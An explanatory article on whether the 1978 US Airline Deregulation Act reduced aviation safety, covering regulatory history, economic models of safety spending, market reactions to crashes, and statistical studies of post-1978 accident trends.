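# Did airline deregulation in 1978 affect aviation safety?

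## What did the 1978 law change, and what did it leave alone?

With the *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978*, the U.S. Congress ended forty years of federal control over American airlines' fares and routes and the entry of new airlines. The deregulation was economic, and Congress meant to keep the safety rules. Critics soon argued that price competition would drive airlines to spend less on maintenance and training, and that inexperienced new airlines would fly less safely than the established ones they undercut. Defenders answered that the death rate had kept falling. The dispute is about how far an airline's economics and safety depend on each other, and American law has reflected different views on this at different times.

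### Forty years of control

Congress created the regulated system in the *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938), which covered prices, routes and safety. *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector and the 1978 Airline Deregulation Act* (Navasarkian, 2022) describes it as the nation's first comprehensive regime for commercial airlines. An airline needed a "certificate of public convenience and necessity" to fly a route. It also had to file its fares with the government and get approval for mergers and for agreements with rivals. The government set minimum safety standards and certified pilots, aircraft and airlines, while an Air Safety Board investigated accidents. A single clause in the act's declaration of policy directed the regulator to "assure the highest degree of safety in, and foster sound economic conditions in" air transportation.

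The federal government separated economic regulation of airlines from safety regulation before 1978. In 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt split the new Civil Aeronautics Authority in two, creating the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which controlled fares and routes until deregulation. At first the CAB also wrote the safety rules and investigated crashes. The *Federal Aviation Act of 1958* kept the CAB as an economic regulator but gave its safety rule-writing to a new Federal Aviation Agency. *Public Law 89-670* (1966) moved that agency into a new Department of Transportation, renamed it the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and transferred crash investigation to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has been independent of the department since 1975.

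By 1978 the CAB decided whether an airline could fly from Chicago to Denver, and at what price. The FAA decided whether the airline's pilots, aircraft and maintenance were safe enough to fly, and it ran air traffic control. The NTSB worked out why aircraft crashed and recommended changes, which the FAA could adopt or reject.

The CAB used its powers to keep the industry much as it found it. *What Deregulation Has Meant for Airline Safety* (1986), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that favoured deregulation, reports that the CAB turned down 79 applications in a row from would-be airlines between 1950 and 1974. From the 1960s economists described the result as a cartel enforced by the government. An ordinary cartel tends to break down because a member cuts its price or an outsider undercuts it, and the CAB prevented both. Unable to compete on price, airlines competed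 through extra flights, newer aircraft and better meals, which raised their costs and so justified higher fares. Economists could also compare the CAB's airlines with Pacific Southwest Airlines in California and Southwest Airlines in Texas, which each flew within only one state, outside the CAB's reach, and charged far less for trips of similar length.

The move toward deregulation began before Congress acted. By October 1975, the Ford White House had drafted a bill to rewrite the CAB's statement of policy (Ford Library, 1975). The CAB relaxed its own controls under its chairman John Robson, and then faster under Alfred Kahn, the economist who held the post under President Jimmy Carter. Any study that treats 1978 as a clean line between a regulated and an unregulated industry is therefore slightly inaccurate, because controls were already loosening before then and the last controls on domestic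 fares remained until 1983.

### How control ended

Congress began by shifting the burden of proof for new domestic routes. Previously, an airline had to show that the public convenience and necessity required the service. Under the new law, the service only had to be consistent with the public convenience and necessity, and anyone who objected had to prove that it was not. The applicant still had to prove itself "fit, willing, and able" to fly. Airlines could also claim routes that other airlines held but had stopped flying. Each year from 1979 to 1981, an established airline could add one nonstop route of its choice with no inquiry into need, and could protect one of its own routes from rivals choosing it in this way.

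Congress let airlines set fares within a range around a standard fare for each route, which was the fare in force on July 1, 1977, adjusted by the CAB for changes in operating costs. The CAB could no longer object to a fare up to 50 percent below the standard or, from July 1979, up to 5 percent above it. On a route with a standard fare of $100, an airline could then charge anything from $50 to $105. The CAB could still stop predatory cuts, and the freedom to raise fares did not apply to an airline that already carried 70 percent or more of a route's passengers.

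The CAB's control over domestic routes expired at the end of 1981, and its control over domestic fares expired on January 1, 1983. The CAB closed on December 31, 1984, and the *Civil Aeronautics Board Sunset Act of 1984* completed the transfer of its remaining duties to other departments. One of these was the fitness test. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, the Secretary of Transportation must still find a new airline fit, willing and able before it can sell tickets. The 1978 law also guaranteed ten years of service to every city and small town on an airline's certificate in October 1978, according to Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act*.

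### The safety clauses

Congress rewrote the CAB's declaration of policy for domestic flights. The new version began with "the assignment and maintenance of safety as the highest priority in air commerce", followed by "the prevention of any deterioration in established safety procedures". The CAB had to consider the Secretary of Transportation's safety recommendations before it authorised a new service. The old pairing of safety with "sound economic conditions" survived only in a parallel list for foreign routes, which the government continued to control. For domestic flights, Congress now wanted "maximum reliance on competitive market forces".

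In a new section 107, Congress declared its intent that the Act "result in no diminution of the high standard of safety in air transportation" that the country had reached by 1978. Every January from 1980, the Secretary had to report how deregulation had affected safety in the past year and how it would affect safety in the next. Each report had to cover accidents, incidents and violations of the rules, the number of enforcement staff the FAA needed, the effect of changes in how airlines operated, and whether the existing rules were still adequate. The Secretary then had to take "those steps necessary" to maintain the standard. Congress also ordered a review of all airline safety rules and inspection procedures by July 1979. It wanted new standards for the small commuter airlines that would serve the guaranteed towns, to give their passengers, as far as feasible, the same level of safety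 as passengers on large airlines. The FAA also overhauled its commuter rules in 1978, so safety regulation of commuter airlines became stricter as economic regulation fell away.

These are duties to watch and report. Nothing in section 107 restores fare control or closes a route if safety gets worse, and the remedy is left to the same department that writes the report. The "no diminution" standard compares later years with 1978. Because the industry's death rate had been falling for decades, safety could meet that standard and still be worse than it would have been without the Act. Most of the serious disagreement is about that hypothetical level, the counterfactual. The clauses have outlasted the CAB. As of July 2026, the U.S. Code's *Policy* section still described safety as "the highest priority in air commerce" among the matters that the Secretary must consider in regulating the industry's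 economics.

### Could money and safety be pulled apart?

The case for separating economic regulation from safety regulation rested on how the agencies already worked. An FAA certificate had never depended on what an airline charged. Charter companies, commuter airlines and airlines flying within a single state had long operated under FAA safety rules with little or no CAB control.

Economic and safety regulation were not fully separate in law. Some FAA safety rules relied on CAB definitions and authority, so the FAA had to issue a temporary regulation on December 12, 1978, seven weeks after the Act. The agency was still extending that regulation when the CAB closed (Federal Register, 1985). Legal definitions could be rewritten, but the more serious worry was that economic deregulation could affect safety.

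FAA rules are minimum standards. An airline may spend more to train its pilots for longer than the rules require, replace parts sooner, hold more spares and buy new aircraft earlier. Under the CAB, airlines paid for this from fares that no rival could undercut, and because they could not win passengers on price, they had some reason to spend on quality, including safety. Without that protection, a struggling airline can legally cut any spending above the minimum. On this view, Congress could lower safety without changing any FAA rule, because airlines that had been well above the minimum would now move closer to it. John Nance, a former Braniff pilot, popularised the related charge that competition was pressing airlines to cut safety spending in his 1986 book *Blind Trust*.

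There are reasons to doubt how much protected profits improved safety. Regulation did not guarantee profits. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, points out that although bankruptcy was rare before 1978, profits still rose and fell and differed between airlines. Nor did anyone earmark the money for safety, and it could as easily go on wages or half-empty flights. Savage also doubts that a "cozy regulated environment" would have paid for newer and safer jets. He thinks airlines would probably have kept the jets of the 1960s anyway, because the design was so successful and fuel became cheaper after 1980, and he notes that specialists still disputed whether the newer computer-controlled jets were safer. This is one economist's judgement about what would have happened without deregulation. Researchers can, however, test the argument that profits pay for safety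 above the minimum. If it is right, less profitable airlines should have worse safety records.

### What happened in the market

The number of airlines more than doubled within eight years. The Heritage Foundation counted 41 airlines with scheduled passenger service in 1978 and 175 in 1986, while Savage gives 60 large jet airlines in 1978 and 148 in 1985, evidently because they define airlines differently. Researchers call airlines that began scheduled interstate service after deregulation "new entrants." People Express and Air Florida were gone within a decade. Southwest, which could now fly beyond Texas, became one of the country's major airlines.

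Fares fell, though by how much depends on the comparison. The Heritage Foundation put the drop at 6 percent after inflation by 1986. Savage and a co-author estimated from 1965 to 1988 data that deregulation itself lowered real fares by 8.6 percent and raised departures by 6.7 percent. *Airline Deregulation at 40*, published for the 2018 anniversary by the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group, claims a drop of more than 40 percent. Fares had been falling for years before 1978, however, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the Act's effect from the earlier trend. Airlines also carried over 50 percent more passengers in 1986 than in 1978.

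Airlines could now also fail. Braniff and Continental both went bankrupt and later emerged. Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts, and by the mid-1990s, airlines that had recently been in it flew about 12 percent of all large-airline departures. Mergers reduced the number of airlines in the later 1980s, and more new ones, including ValuJet, entered in the early 1990s.

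Once airlines no longer needed approval for their routes, the large ones rebuilt their networks around hubs, where passengers from many towns arrive at about the same time, change planes and fly out again. Hubs are attractive because an airline that flies from one to 30 cities operates only 30 routes but can sell tickets between 435 pairs of those cities. Savage cites a congressional audit that found small communities had 50 percent more departures in 1995 than in 1978, but fewer nonstop destinations. Many of those flights were on commuter airlines that had replaced jet service. Commuter airlines fly small aircraft on short routes, usually to feed a larger airline's hub.

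### Counting accidents

The shift to small aircraft matters for the statistics because the FAA regulates large and small airlines under different rules. Part 121 covers the large scheduled airlines, and the less strict Part 135 covered commuter airlines with small aircraft. From 1978 the dividing line was 30 seats, and in 1997 the FAA lowered it to 10. Commuter airlines also kept buying bigger aircraft, and by 1994, 60 percent of their passenger-miles were in aircraft with more than 30 seats, which came under Part 121. A Part 135 accident rate for 1980 therefore covers a rather different set of airlines from one for 1995.

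Officially, an accident is an event between boarding and leaving the aircraft that causes death, serious injury or substantial aircraft damage. An incident is a hazardous event that causes none of these. Because fatal accidents are rare, yearly death tolls vary widely, and researchers often average over five years. The major scheduled US airlines, for example, had 4 deaths in 1984 and 197 in 1985. Incidents are much more common and so provide more data, but the number recorded depends partly on how readily pilots and airlines report them.

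Any fair comparison also has to allow for the amount of flying, and the choice of divisor changes the answer. Most crashes happen around take-off and landing, so an extra hour of cruising adds little risk. Accidents per million departures track that hazard most closely. Deaths per million boardings come nearest to a passenger's chance of dying on a given flight. Deaths per billion passenger miles are useful for comparing aircraft with cars, but they flatter long flights. Savage's figures for the mid-1990s show how far apart the measures can be:

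| 1992–96 (Savage) | Part 121 | Part 135 | Part 135 as a multiple of Part 121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per million departures | 2.98 | 4.41 | 1.5 |
| Fatal accidents per million departures | 0.34 | 1.06 | 3.1 |
| Passenger deaths per million boardings | 0.26 | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| Passenger deaths per billion passenger miles | 0.27 | 1.56 | 5.8 |

Commuter flying under Part 135 looks 1.5 times as dangerous per boarding as flying on a Part 121 airline, and almost six times as dangerous per mile. The two figures differ because the average trip was 240 miles on a Part 135 airline and 990 miles on a Part 121 one, so the risk of each commuter boarding was spread over about a quarter of the miles.

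The same effect distorts trends. The average journey on the large airlines lengthened from 825 miles in 1978 to 990 in the mid-1990s, so deaths per mile would have dropped by about 17 percent even if the risk of a flight had not changed. Rates per flight hour, which the Heritage Foundation used to argue that deregulation had done no harm, have the same weakness, since a longer flight adds hours without adding a landing. Crashes also became easier to survive. According to Savage, the average accident killed 80 percent of the passengers aboard in the 1950s and less than 40 percent by the 1990s. The death rate can therefore fall while accidents per departure stay level.

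## Why might competition make airlines less safe, or fail to?

FAA rules set a minimum, and each airline decides how much to spend on safety beyond it. Economists analyse that decision much like any other business spending, to explain which airlines competition might push down toward the minimum and why others might hardly change.

### What an airline gets for its money

According to Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, an airline weighs the cost of extra training, maintenance or newer aircraft against the lower insurance premiums, lower wages and higher fares that come with being seen as safe. These benefits arise because insurers, staff and passengers all have reason to penalise an airline they think is dangerous.

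Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, writes the cost side as an equation. Let S be the probability that a flight ends without a crash, e(S) the cost per flight of the prevention needed to reach that probability, and D the airline's loss from a crash. The airline's expected safety cost per flight is then:

ESC(S) = e(S) + (1 − S) × D

D covers the wrecked aircraft, compensation, higher insurance premiums afterwards and business lost when passengers stay away. Each further gain in S costs more than the last, so as S increases, the airline's total cost falls at first and then rises. This cost is lowest where one more dollar of prevention saves one dollar of expected crash losses. A rational airline would never choose less safety than that, because spending more on prevention would lower its total cost and also please its passengers. It chooses more only if passengers will pay for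 it or the FAA requires it.

According to Rose, market forces alone determine an airline's safety spending only if it would exceed the FAA's rules anyway. An airline that would rather spend less than the rules require weighs the cost of complying against the chance of being caught and the penalty.

Suppose a training programme costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a crash by one percentage point. If a crash would cost the airline $300 million and it has no insurance, the programme saves an average of $3 million a year. A solvent airline would therefore buy it and come out $1 million ahead on average. The number of rivals does not enter this calculation, so competition can affect the choice only indirectly, by changing what the owners stand to lose, how much cash they have, or what passengers will pay.

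### Airlines short of money or time

Limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than their stake in the company. If the airline's owners have only $50 million at stake, a crash costs them $50 million, and creditors and victims bear the other $250 million. The programme is then worth only $0.5 million a year to the owners, so they don't buy it. With these figures, any airline whose owners have less than $200 million at stake will turn the programme down, although it is still just as worthwhile for everyone else.

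Jeremy Bulow and John Shoven (1978) and Devra Golbe (1981) developed the theory behind this example. As Moses and Savage (1990) summarise it in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, a firm close to bankruptcy might choose low safety because its shareholders would escape the cost of an accident. Moses and Savage object that another airline usually buys a troubled one, and that a crash lowers the price it will pay. Owners who could sell the company to a rival for $250 million still have that much to lose, so the programme is worth $2.5 million to them and they buy it. Golbe later concluded that theory does not settle whether higher profits make an airline safer or less safe. Economists have therefore looked for the answer in accident records (see "Do airlines in financial trouble have more accidents?").

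Even an airline that would gain from the programme may not have $2 million to spare. If lenders refuse it credit or charge too much, it postpones the spending and accepts the extra risk. Rose cites economic models of such "liquidity constraints", which apply to firms far from bankruptcy. Fare competition makes both problems more likely because it can reduce an airline's profits, and with them its cash and its owners' stake.

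A cut in safety spending also saves money now, while any crashes it causes come later, at unknown dates. Pilots trained in good years remain well trained for a while, and aircraft bought then are still fairly new. Rose thought an immediate effect unlikely, and so compared each year's accidents with the previous year's profits. Savage adds that even a very careless airline may go several years without a visibly higher crash rate. The 35 large airlines in Rose's data averaged 0.165 fatal accidents per airline per year between 1957 and 1986, or about one every six years. If such accidents happen at random, an average airline that doubled its risk would still have a better than one-in-three chance of going three years without one.

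Delayed benefits discourage safety spending most at airlines that may not survive to receive them. Suppose a safety programme costs $2 million now and yields a $3 million benefit in three years, and the airline has a 50% chance of surviving that long. The expected benefit to its owners is only $1.5 million, so they don't fund the programme.

Savage calls it "avaricious" cheating when an airline knowingly cuts back on accident prevention but still charges the fare of a normally safe airline. The airline may be facing bankruptcy, or it may want to raise its share price, attract a buyer or show that a merger has produced the promised savings. He thinks "involuntary" cheating is also possible, because managers don't know exactly how safety is produced. He draws on the psychologist James Reason, who compared a company's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. An accident happens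 only when the holes line up, so an airline can remove a defence, save money and usually see no ill effect. Savage credits John Nance with the point that the vice president in charge of maintenance has trouble resisting a budget cut when nobody can say how much risk it adds.

### Why airlines rarely compete on safety

Passengers could prevent much of this by paying more to fly on safer airlines. Suppose the training programme cost $4 million instead of $2 million. The $3 million saved on crashes would no longer cover the cost, but it would if two million passengers each paid an extra dollar. If passengers can't tell that the airline has become safer, they won't pay the dollar, and the airline won't buy the programme. George Akerlof showed in 1970 that in the extreme case, where buyers cannot distinguish good sellers from bad, no seller has a reason to offer high quality. For airlines, this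 would mean that competition pushes safety down to the level that minimises each company's own costs.

Savage finds it puzzling that airlines don't seem to compete by offering different levels of safety. While the CAB fixed fares, two airlines on a route would have tended to offer similar quality, each aiming for the average passenger's tastes. Once airlines can set their own fares, identical ones can compete only on price, which drives their profits to zero. Both would earn more if one offered exceptional safety at a high fare and the other offered less at a low fare. Yet statistical studies usually find no clear difference between the safety records of similar airlines in the same region, and airlines hardly mention safety in their advertising.

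He attributes this mainly to passengers' ignorance. Passengers can easily compare fares, schedules and legroom, but crashes are so rare, and their causes often so odd, that an airline's recent record is a poor guide to its future safety. Data on engine shutdowns or pilot errors are hard to obtain and interpret. Airlines can't easily advertise their safety either, because claiming to crash less than their rivals reminds everyone that aircraft crash. At most they can hint at it, for instance by praising their mechanics' experience. It is easier to stand out through schedules and frequent-flier schemes. FAA rules also prohibit the cheapest and least safe kind of service.

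Passengers can sometimes see a difference in safety, or think they can. Savage cites Arnold Barnett's figures for 2000 to 2007, when the risk of death per flight was about 1 in 14 million on airlines from traditional first-world countries and about 1 in 800,000 on those from the least safe group of developing countries. Where both groups fly the same route, safety is part of the passenger's choice.

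Akerlof's extreme case does not seem to have happened in American aviation, where safety is very high. Savage suggests that passengers can recognise a "notorious" airline even if they can't rank the ordinary ones. People also fear flying out of proportion to its risk. When Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people about 30 common hazards in 1978, commercial aviation had the highest "dread" score, well above handguns and motorcycles. Passengers with this fear will pay a great deal for safe flying in general, but not for one airline's small advantage over another. An airline therefore earns little from being safer than its competitors, and passengers may not notice for years if it becomes less safe.

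### Do markets punish crashes?

Crashes get more public attention than other safety news, so economists have measured how investors, insurers and passengers respond to them. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) reviewed studies of crashes up to 1989. Some used the fall in an airline's share price in the days after a crash to estimate how much future profit investors expected the airline to lose.

Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman studied 62 fatal accidents with passengers aboard between 1962 and 1985. The airline's shares fell by about 1.3 percent on the first trading day and 1.5 percent over two days, an average loss of $12 million in 1990 dollars. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney compared crashes by who was at fault. After 34 crashes caused by pilot error, shares fell 1.6 percent in one day and 2.3 percent in two, or between $22 million and $31 million. After 22 crashes for which the airline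 was not at fault, the fall was about half as large. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors penalize an airline only when it is at fault, but Rose notes that the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two groups differ.

These losses are small beside the full cost of a crash, mostly because airlines insure their aircraft and their liability almost completely. In the invented example, the owners bore the whole $300 million. If insurance cut their loss to $31 million, the programme would save them only about $0.3 million a year, and even a healthy airline would refuse it. Insurers could restore the incentive by charging careless airlines more, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Moses and Savage write that premiums usually depend on the whole industry's safety record, not the individual airline's. Mitchell and Maloney estimated that in the five years after an at-fault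 crash, an airline paid extra liability premiums totalling about 90 percent of one year's premium. Together with higher premiums on its aircraft, this cost the airline about $10 million, a third to a half of the fall in its share value.

Passengers seem to react only briefly to crashes. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that airlines lost almost no traffic after crashes between 1960 and 1977. After 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, airlines lost the equivalent of 10 to 15 percent of one month's passengers, mostly within two months, though the estimate is barely statistically significant. Savage reports a stronger effect in Taiwan, where Jinn-Tsai Wong and Wan-Chen Yeh found that an airline lost about 22 percent of its monthly traffic for two and a half months, and its rivals about 5 percent. Savage warns that airlines may cut fares after a crash, which would hide some of the loss.

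The American traffic figures imply lost revenue of more than $100 million per crash, which is hard to square with a $12 million fall in share value. Airlines could not have saved the difference by carrying fewer people for a few weeks. Rivals did not clearly gain the missing passengers either, which would mean that most of them stayed at home. Rose considered the question open. Even if the whole $100 million were lost profit, the hypothetical programme would be worth only $1 million a year to the airline's owners, half of what it costs.

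The strongest market reaction on record involved an aircraft maker, and the FAA may have had more to do with it than passengers did. In May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. Shares in the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10 percent in four days and another 10 percent when the FAA grounded every DC-10. American's shares fell 5.3 percent at the grounding, and those of other airlines that flew the DC-10 fell 2.9 percent. Passengers on 18 routes did not systematically avoid the aircraft in the following months. After a United Airlines DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, the manufacturer's shares hardly moved relative to the market. One in three passengers who booked in the two weeks after the crash avoided the DC-10, but within eight weeks bookings were almost back to normal.

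The threat of losing its reputation might keep an airline careful about safety even if the reaction to a crash is weak. If people already expect a good airline to crash once in a great while, they learn little from a single crash and have no reason to punish the airline for it. But passengers who cannot judge airlines at all would react just as weakly, and Rose concludes that studies of this kind can't tell the two situations apart.

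### Nance, Dempsey and the reply

The critics' case combines several of these mechanisms. Nance (2000), summarizing his book *Blind Trust*, blames low-cost airlines run by people who understood little about safety. He argues that they "pressed established and safe airlines to lower their standards and their costs" while an overwhelmed FAA failed to stop them. He thinks the damage would have been far worse without Crew Resource Management, which trains pilots to work as a team and to speak up about one another's mistakes. Publishers Weekly's review of *Blind Trust* noted that Nance did not want the pre-1978 system back.

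Paul Stephen Dempsey, a transportation law professor at the University of Denver, put more weight on the industry's finances. McKenzie, in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, quotes his claim that the strains of price competition "have had a deleterious effect upon carrier safety." Dempsey and Goetz (1992), in *Airline Deregulation Mythology*, counted more than 200 bankruptcies and 50 mergers, and complained that Americans now flew the "oldest and most repainted fleet" in the developed world. They estimated that 30 percent of the country's fleet capacity was in or near bankruptcy in 1991. If that is right, limited liability could have weakened the safety incentives of airlines carrying a large share of passengers. Unlike Nance, Dempsey wanted some economic control restored. In a study for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, he proposed regulating fares to reflect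 costs, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported.

Defenders of deregulation answered that airlines have every reason to be safe. *Airline Safety*, a Heritage Foundation paper (Gattuso 2013), argues that "no one makes money by putting passengers in danger" and cites Air Florida and ValuJet, which crashed in 1982 and 1996. The airline pilot John Doherty says in *Reason* magazine's *Crashing for Dollars?* that Air Florida never recovered from the bad publicity. Air Florida and ValuJet were young, low-fare airlines, though, and American and United survived crashes. The two failures suggest that a crash can ruin a small airline, but Gattuso's claim is too strong for an owner with little left to lose, who can save money by taking risks and be lucky enough to avoid a crash.

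Doherty also observes that all but two of the dozen disasters in *Blind Trust* happened before deregulation. This weakens the book as evidence about the 1978 Act, though a book published in 1986 could hardly have drawn on many later crashes. Doherty makes a better point about the FAA. Nance shows that the agency was understaffed and let unfit airlines fly, and Doherty replies that this is a failure of regulation, not of the market. They largely agree on the facts but differ on whether to blame deregulation for them. Moses and Savage address this question by separating any fall in safety caused by the industry's new economics from any caused by the government's failure to expand inspection and airports to match. They blame the government for the second kind, but they also observe that governments that favour deregulation often favour holding down public spending, so the two may well occur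 together.

Moses and Savage also question whether a fall in safety would necessarily be bad. If airlines that could not compete on price spent too much on quality, including safety, some passengers would prefer slightly more risk in exchange for a much cheaper ticket. But this argument requires passengers to know what they are choosing, and Savage's later work casts doubt on whether they do.

The last dispute is about whether competition erodes the safety margin that airlines keep above the legal minimum. Flight Safety Foundation's *The Devil's Advocate* (1989) describes a "cushion of operational safety" that airlines had built through their own practices, such as airborne radar, which one airline adopted against the wishes of others. Competition then made airlines review the cost of these practices. Richard McKenzie, an economist who defended deregulation, conceded that fare competition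 could lead airlines to give up some of this margin. Critics warned that the crashes would come later. When Ralph Nader and Wesley Smith repeated this warning in the 1990s, *Reason*'s *Plane Truth* (1994) pointed out that the senator they quoted had issued it seven years earlier and the epidemic of crashes had not come. A delay could explain a few years without more crashes, but that explanation becomes less plausible with each year. Even without more crashes, a smaller margin might have made safety improve more slowly than it otherwise would have.

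## Did accident rates get worse after 1978?

Accident rates at large US airlines were lower after 1978 than before on every common measure. The rates had been falling since the 1950s, so economists checked whether the trend changed after 1978. Most found no change, but accidents per departure stopped falling around 1980.

### The record of the large airlines

The number of accidents fell by almost four-fifths between 1960 and 1980, while the distance airlines flew more than doubled. The counts in the table come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*, and the last column shows accidents divided by distance flown.

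| Year | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Aircraft-miles (millions) | Accidents per 100 million aircraft-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 90 | 17 | 1,130 | 7.96 |
| 1970 | 55 | 8 | 2,685 | 2.05 |
| 1975 | 37 | 3 | 2,478 | 1.49 |
| 1980 | 19 | 1 | 2,924 | 0.65 |
| 1985 | 21 | 7 | 3,631 | 0.58 |
| 1990 | 24 | 6 | 4,948 | 0.49 |
| 1995 | 36 | 3 | 5,654 | 0.64 |
| 1999 | 52 | 2 | 6,793 | 0.77 |

Nearly all of the fall came before 1980. The rise in the late 1990s is probably due in part to a change in what counts as a large airline, because in 1997 the FAA moved aircraft with 10 to 30 seats into Part 121. Accidents rose from 38 in 1996 to 49 in 1997, but they had already jumped from 23 in 1994 to 36 in 1995, before the rule changed.

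Defenders of deregulation often compared averages from before and after 1978. McKenzie found that the major domestic airlines' accidents fell from an average of 46.5 a year in 1955–77 to 21.6 in 1978–90, fatal accidents from 6.3 to 3.8, and deaths from 168 to 122. The earlier average includes the 1950s, when large airlines still flew propeller aircraft, which makes later periods look safer by comparison. Oster (2012), in *Airline Safety After Deregulation*, used shorter periods and only the airlines that the CAB had already licensed. Their fatal accidents fell from 0.46 per million departures in 1970–78 to 0.22 in 1979–85, and passenger deaths fell from 0.42 to 0.30 per million boardings. Rose reports a similar comparison by Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins (1989), who found that a passenger's risk of death on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million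 in 1979–86.

All three have the same weakness as the before-and-after comparisons of fares: the rate was already falling.

### Did the trend break?

Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, dealt with this by estimating the trend and the change together. She fitted an equation to each year's accidents from 1955 to 1986:

ln(accident rate) = B0 + B1 × TIME + B2 × DEREG

TIME counts the years. DEREG is 0 up to 1977 and 1 from 1978 onward. Taking the logarithm turns a steady percentage fall into a straight line with slope B1. B2 measures how far the rates from 1978 onward lie above or below that line. If deregulation had made flying more dangerous, B2 would be positive. A value of 0.2 would mean a rate about 22 percent above the trend.

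Rose found that accidents per departure fell by 6.4 percent a year, which halves the rate about every 11 years. Her equation accounted for roughly 90 percent of the variation between years. Accidents after 1978 were below the trend, but the gap was larger than chance would easily explain only for the raw number of accidents, which was about 30 percent below. She also fitted the trend to 1955–77 alone and extended it. The actual rates in the early 1980s were close to the projection or slightly below it.

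Her estimate also gives a trend to compare with Oster's figures. The midpoints of his two periods are eight years apart, and a rate falling 6.4 percent a year drops by about 40 percent in that time. His airlines' fatal accidents fell by 52 percent and their passenger deaths per boarding by 29 percent. One measure fell faster than the old trend and the other more slowly, which is roughly what one would expect if the trend had continued with a lot of random variation.

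Deregulation might have slowed the improvement in safety a little each year rather than causing a single jump in accident rates. In her 1991 review, Rose also tried a variable that counts the years since deregulation, using data up to 1990, and again found no effect that she could distinguish from zero. She noticed that accident rates for 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the trend line. Four years were too few to tell whether the true risk had risen, and she doubted that an effect that first appeared ten years after the Act was caused by it.

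In 1990, Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler fitted the same kind of equation to deaths per ten million passenger-miles and also found no break. Deaths are harder to use in such an equation because one crash can kill nobody or 250 people, and because zero, the figure for a year with no deaths, has no logarithm. Rose's data had no fatal accidents in 1980, so she had to add a special term for that year. This is one reason she put more weight on total accidents.

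In *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety*, the economists McKenzie and Shughart studied deaths on scheduled domestic flights from 1972 to 1986. They expected to find that deregulation had increased deaths. The death rate fell from an average of 1.19 per billion passenger-miles in 1972–78 to 0.48 in 1979–86, so they tested whether it would have fallen further without deregulation. After accounting for the downward trend, the amount of flying, and the numbers of FAA inspectors and air traffic controllers, they found that deregulation had no detectable effect on the number of deaths. They estimated that it had increased passenger-miles by an average of 11.4 percent, but found no detectable effect from the extra flying either.

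McKenzie and Shughart detected no effect of deregulation on deaths, but they also detected no effect of the amount of flying. More flights mean more chances to crash, so deaths should rise with flying if nothing else changes. They probably could not detect this because they had only 15 years of data and deaths varied so much, from 460 in 1974 to 7 in 1986. The same variation would hide a moderate effect of deregulation, so that finding calls for caution. They also suggested that deregulation had, if anything, slightly lowered the death rate, since it increased flying and had no detectable effect on deaths. This treats the failure to detect an effect as a measurement of zero. McKenzie later reported that they had extended the study back to 1964 with the same result, which adds data but still uses deaths as the measure.

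### Savage's test

By the mid-1990s, enough years had passed since deregulation for a more demanding test. Savage first repeated the regressions of Rose and of Kanafani and Keeler with data up to 1996 and, like them, found no break. He then fitted separate trends to accidents per departure and deaths per passenger-mile, using only 1960–78 data, and extended them to the mid-1990s.

Deaths per mile stayed close to the trend line until 1994. Then five aircraft crashed in flight within three years, killing everyone or almost everyone aboard. Even with those crashes, the risk per mile was half what it had been in 1980.

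The decline in accidents per departure slowed in the 1980s and then stopped. The rate fell by an average of 5.6 percent a year in the 1960s and 8.2 percent in the 1970s, but by only 2.1 percent a year in the 1980s, and it rose slightly in the first half of the 1990s. As a rough calculation, if the rate was about 3 per million departures in 1980 and had kept falling by 7 percent a year, it would have been about 1 by 1994. The actual average for 1992–96 was 2.98.

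Savage's regressions showed no break, yet his extended line shows a large gap, probably partly because of how Rose's DEREG term works. The term measures how far accident rates in the later years were, on average, above or below a trend fitted to all the years. Rates were a little below the trend in the early 1980s and a little above it in the late 1980s, so the differences can cancel out. The flat years also pull the fitted trend toward them. The extended line avoids both problems, but it depends completely on the assumption that the pace of the 1960s and 1970s would have continued.

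### Why did accidents stop falling?

Accidents per departure stopped falling within about two years of the Act, just as new fares and routes were changing the industry, which fits the critics' case. Savage thinks deregulation could plausibly have caused this only by holding back new technology. In 1996 the domestic fleet still relied mainly on Boeing 727s and DC-9s, as it had in 1980, and air traffic control was much the same. The large safety gains of the 1960s had come with jets and better radar, and the 1980s brought no comparable advance.

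Savage doubts that deregulation caused this pause. The government runs air traffic control, and he sees no reason why the FAA's troubled attempts to modernise it would have gone better if the CAB had still been setting fares. The extra passengers even brought more ticket-tax money into the fund that pays for it. The critics have a stronger case on aircraft, because airlines buy those with their own money, and Savage relies on his judgement that a regulated industry would have kept the older jets too. Newer jets do have better records. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives the 727 and the DC-9 more than 0.7 crashes that killed someone aboard and wrecked the aircraft per million departures, against less than 0.1 for the 737 models that airlines started flying in the late 1990s. Part of that difference is due to when and where the aircraft flew. The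 727 made most of its flights in decades when navigation and pilot training were worse for every type.

Longer flights help explain why Savage's two measures diverged, but not why accidents levelled off. If deaths per mile halved while the average journey grew by 20 percent, the risk of death per boarding must still have fallen by about 40 percent. Much of the remaining difference between the measures arose because more people survived crashes.

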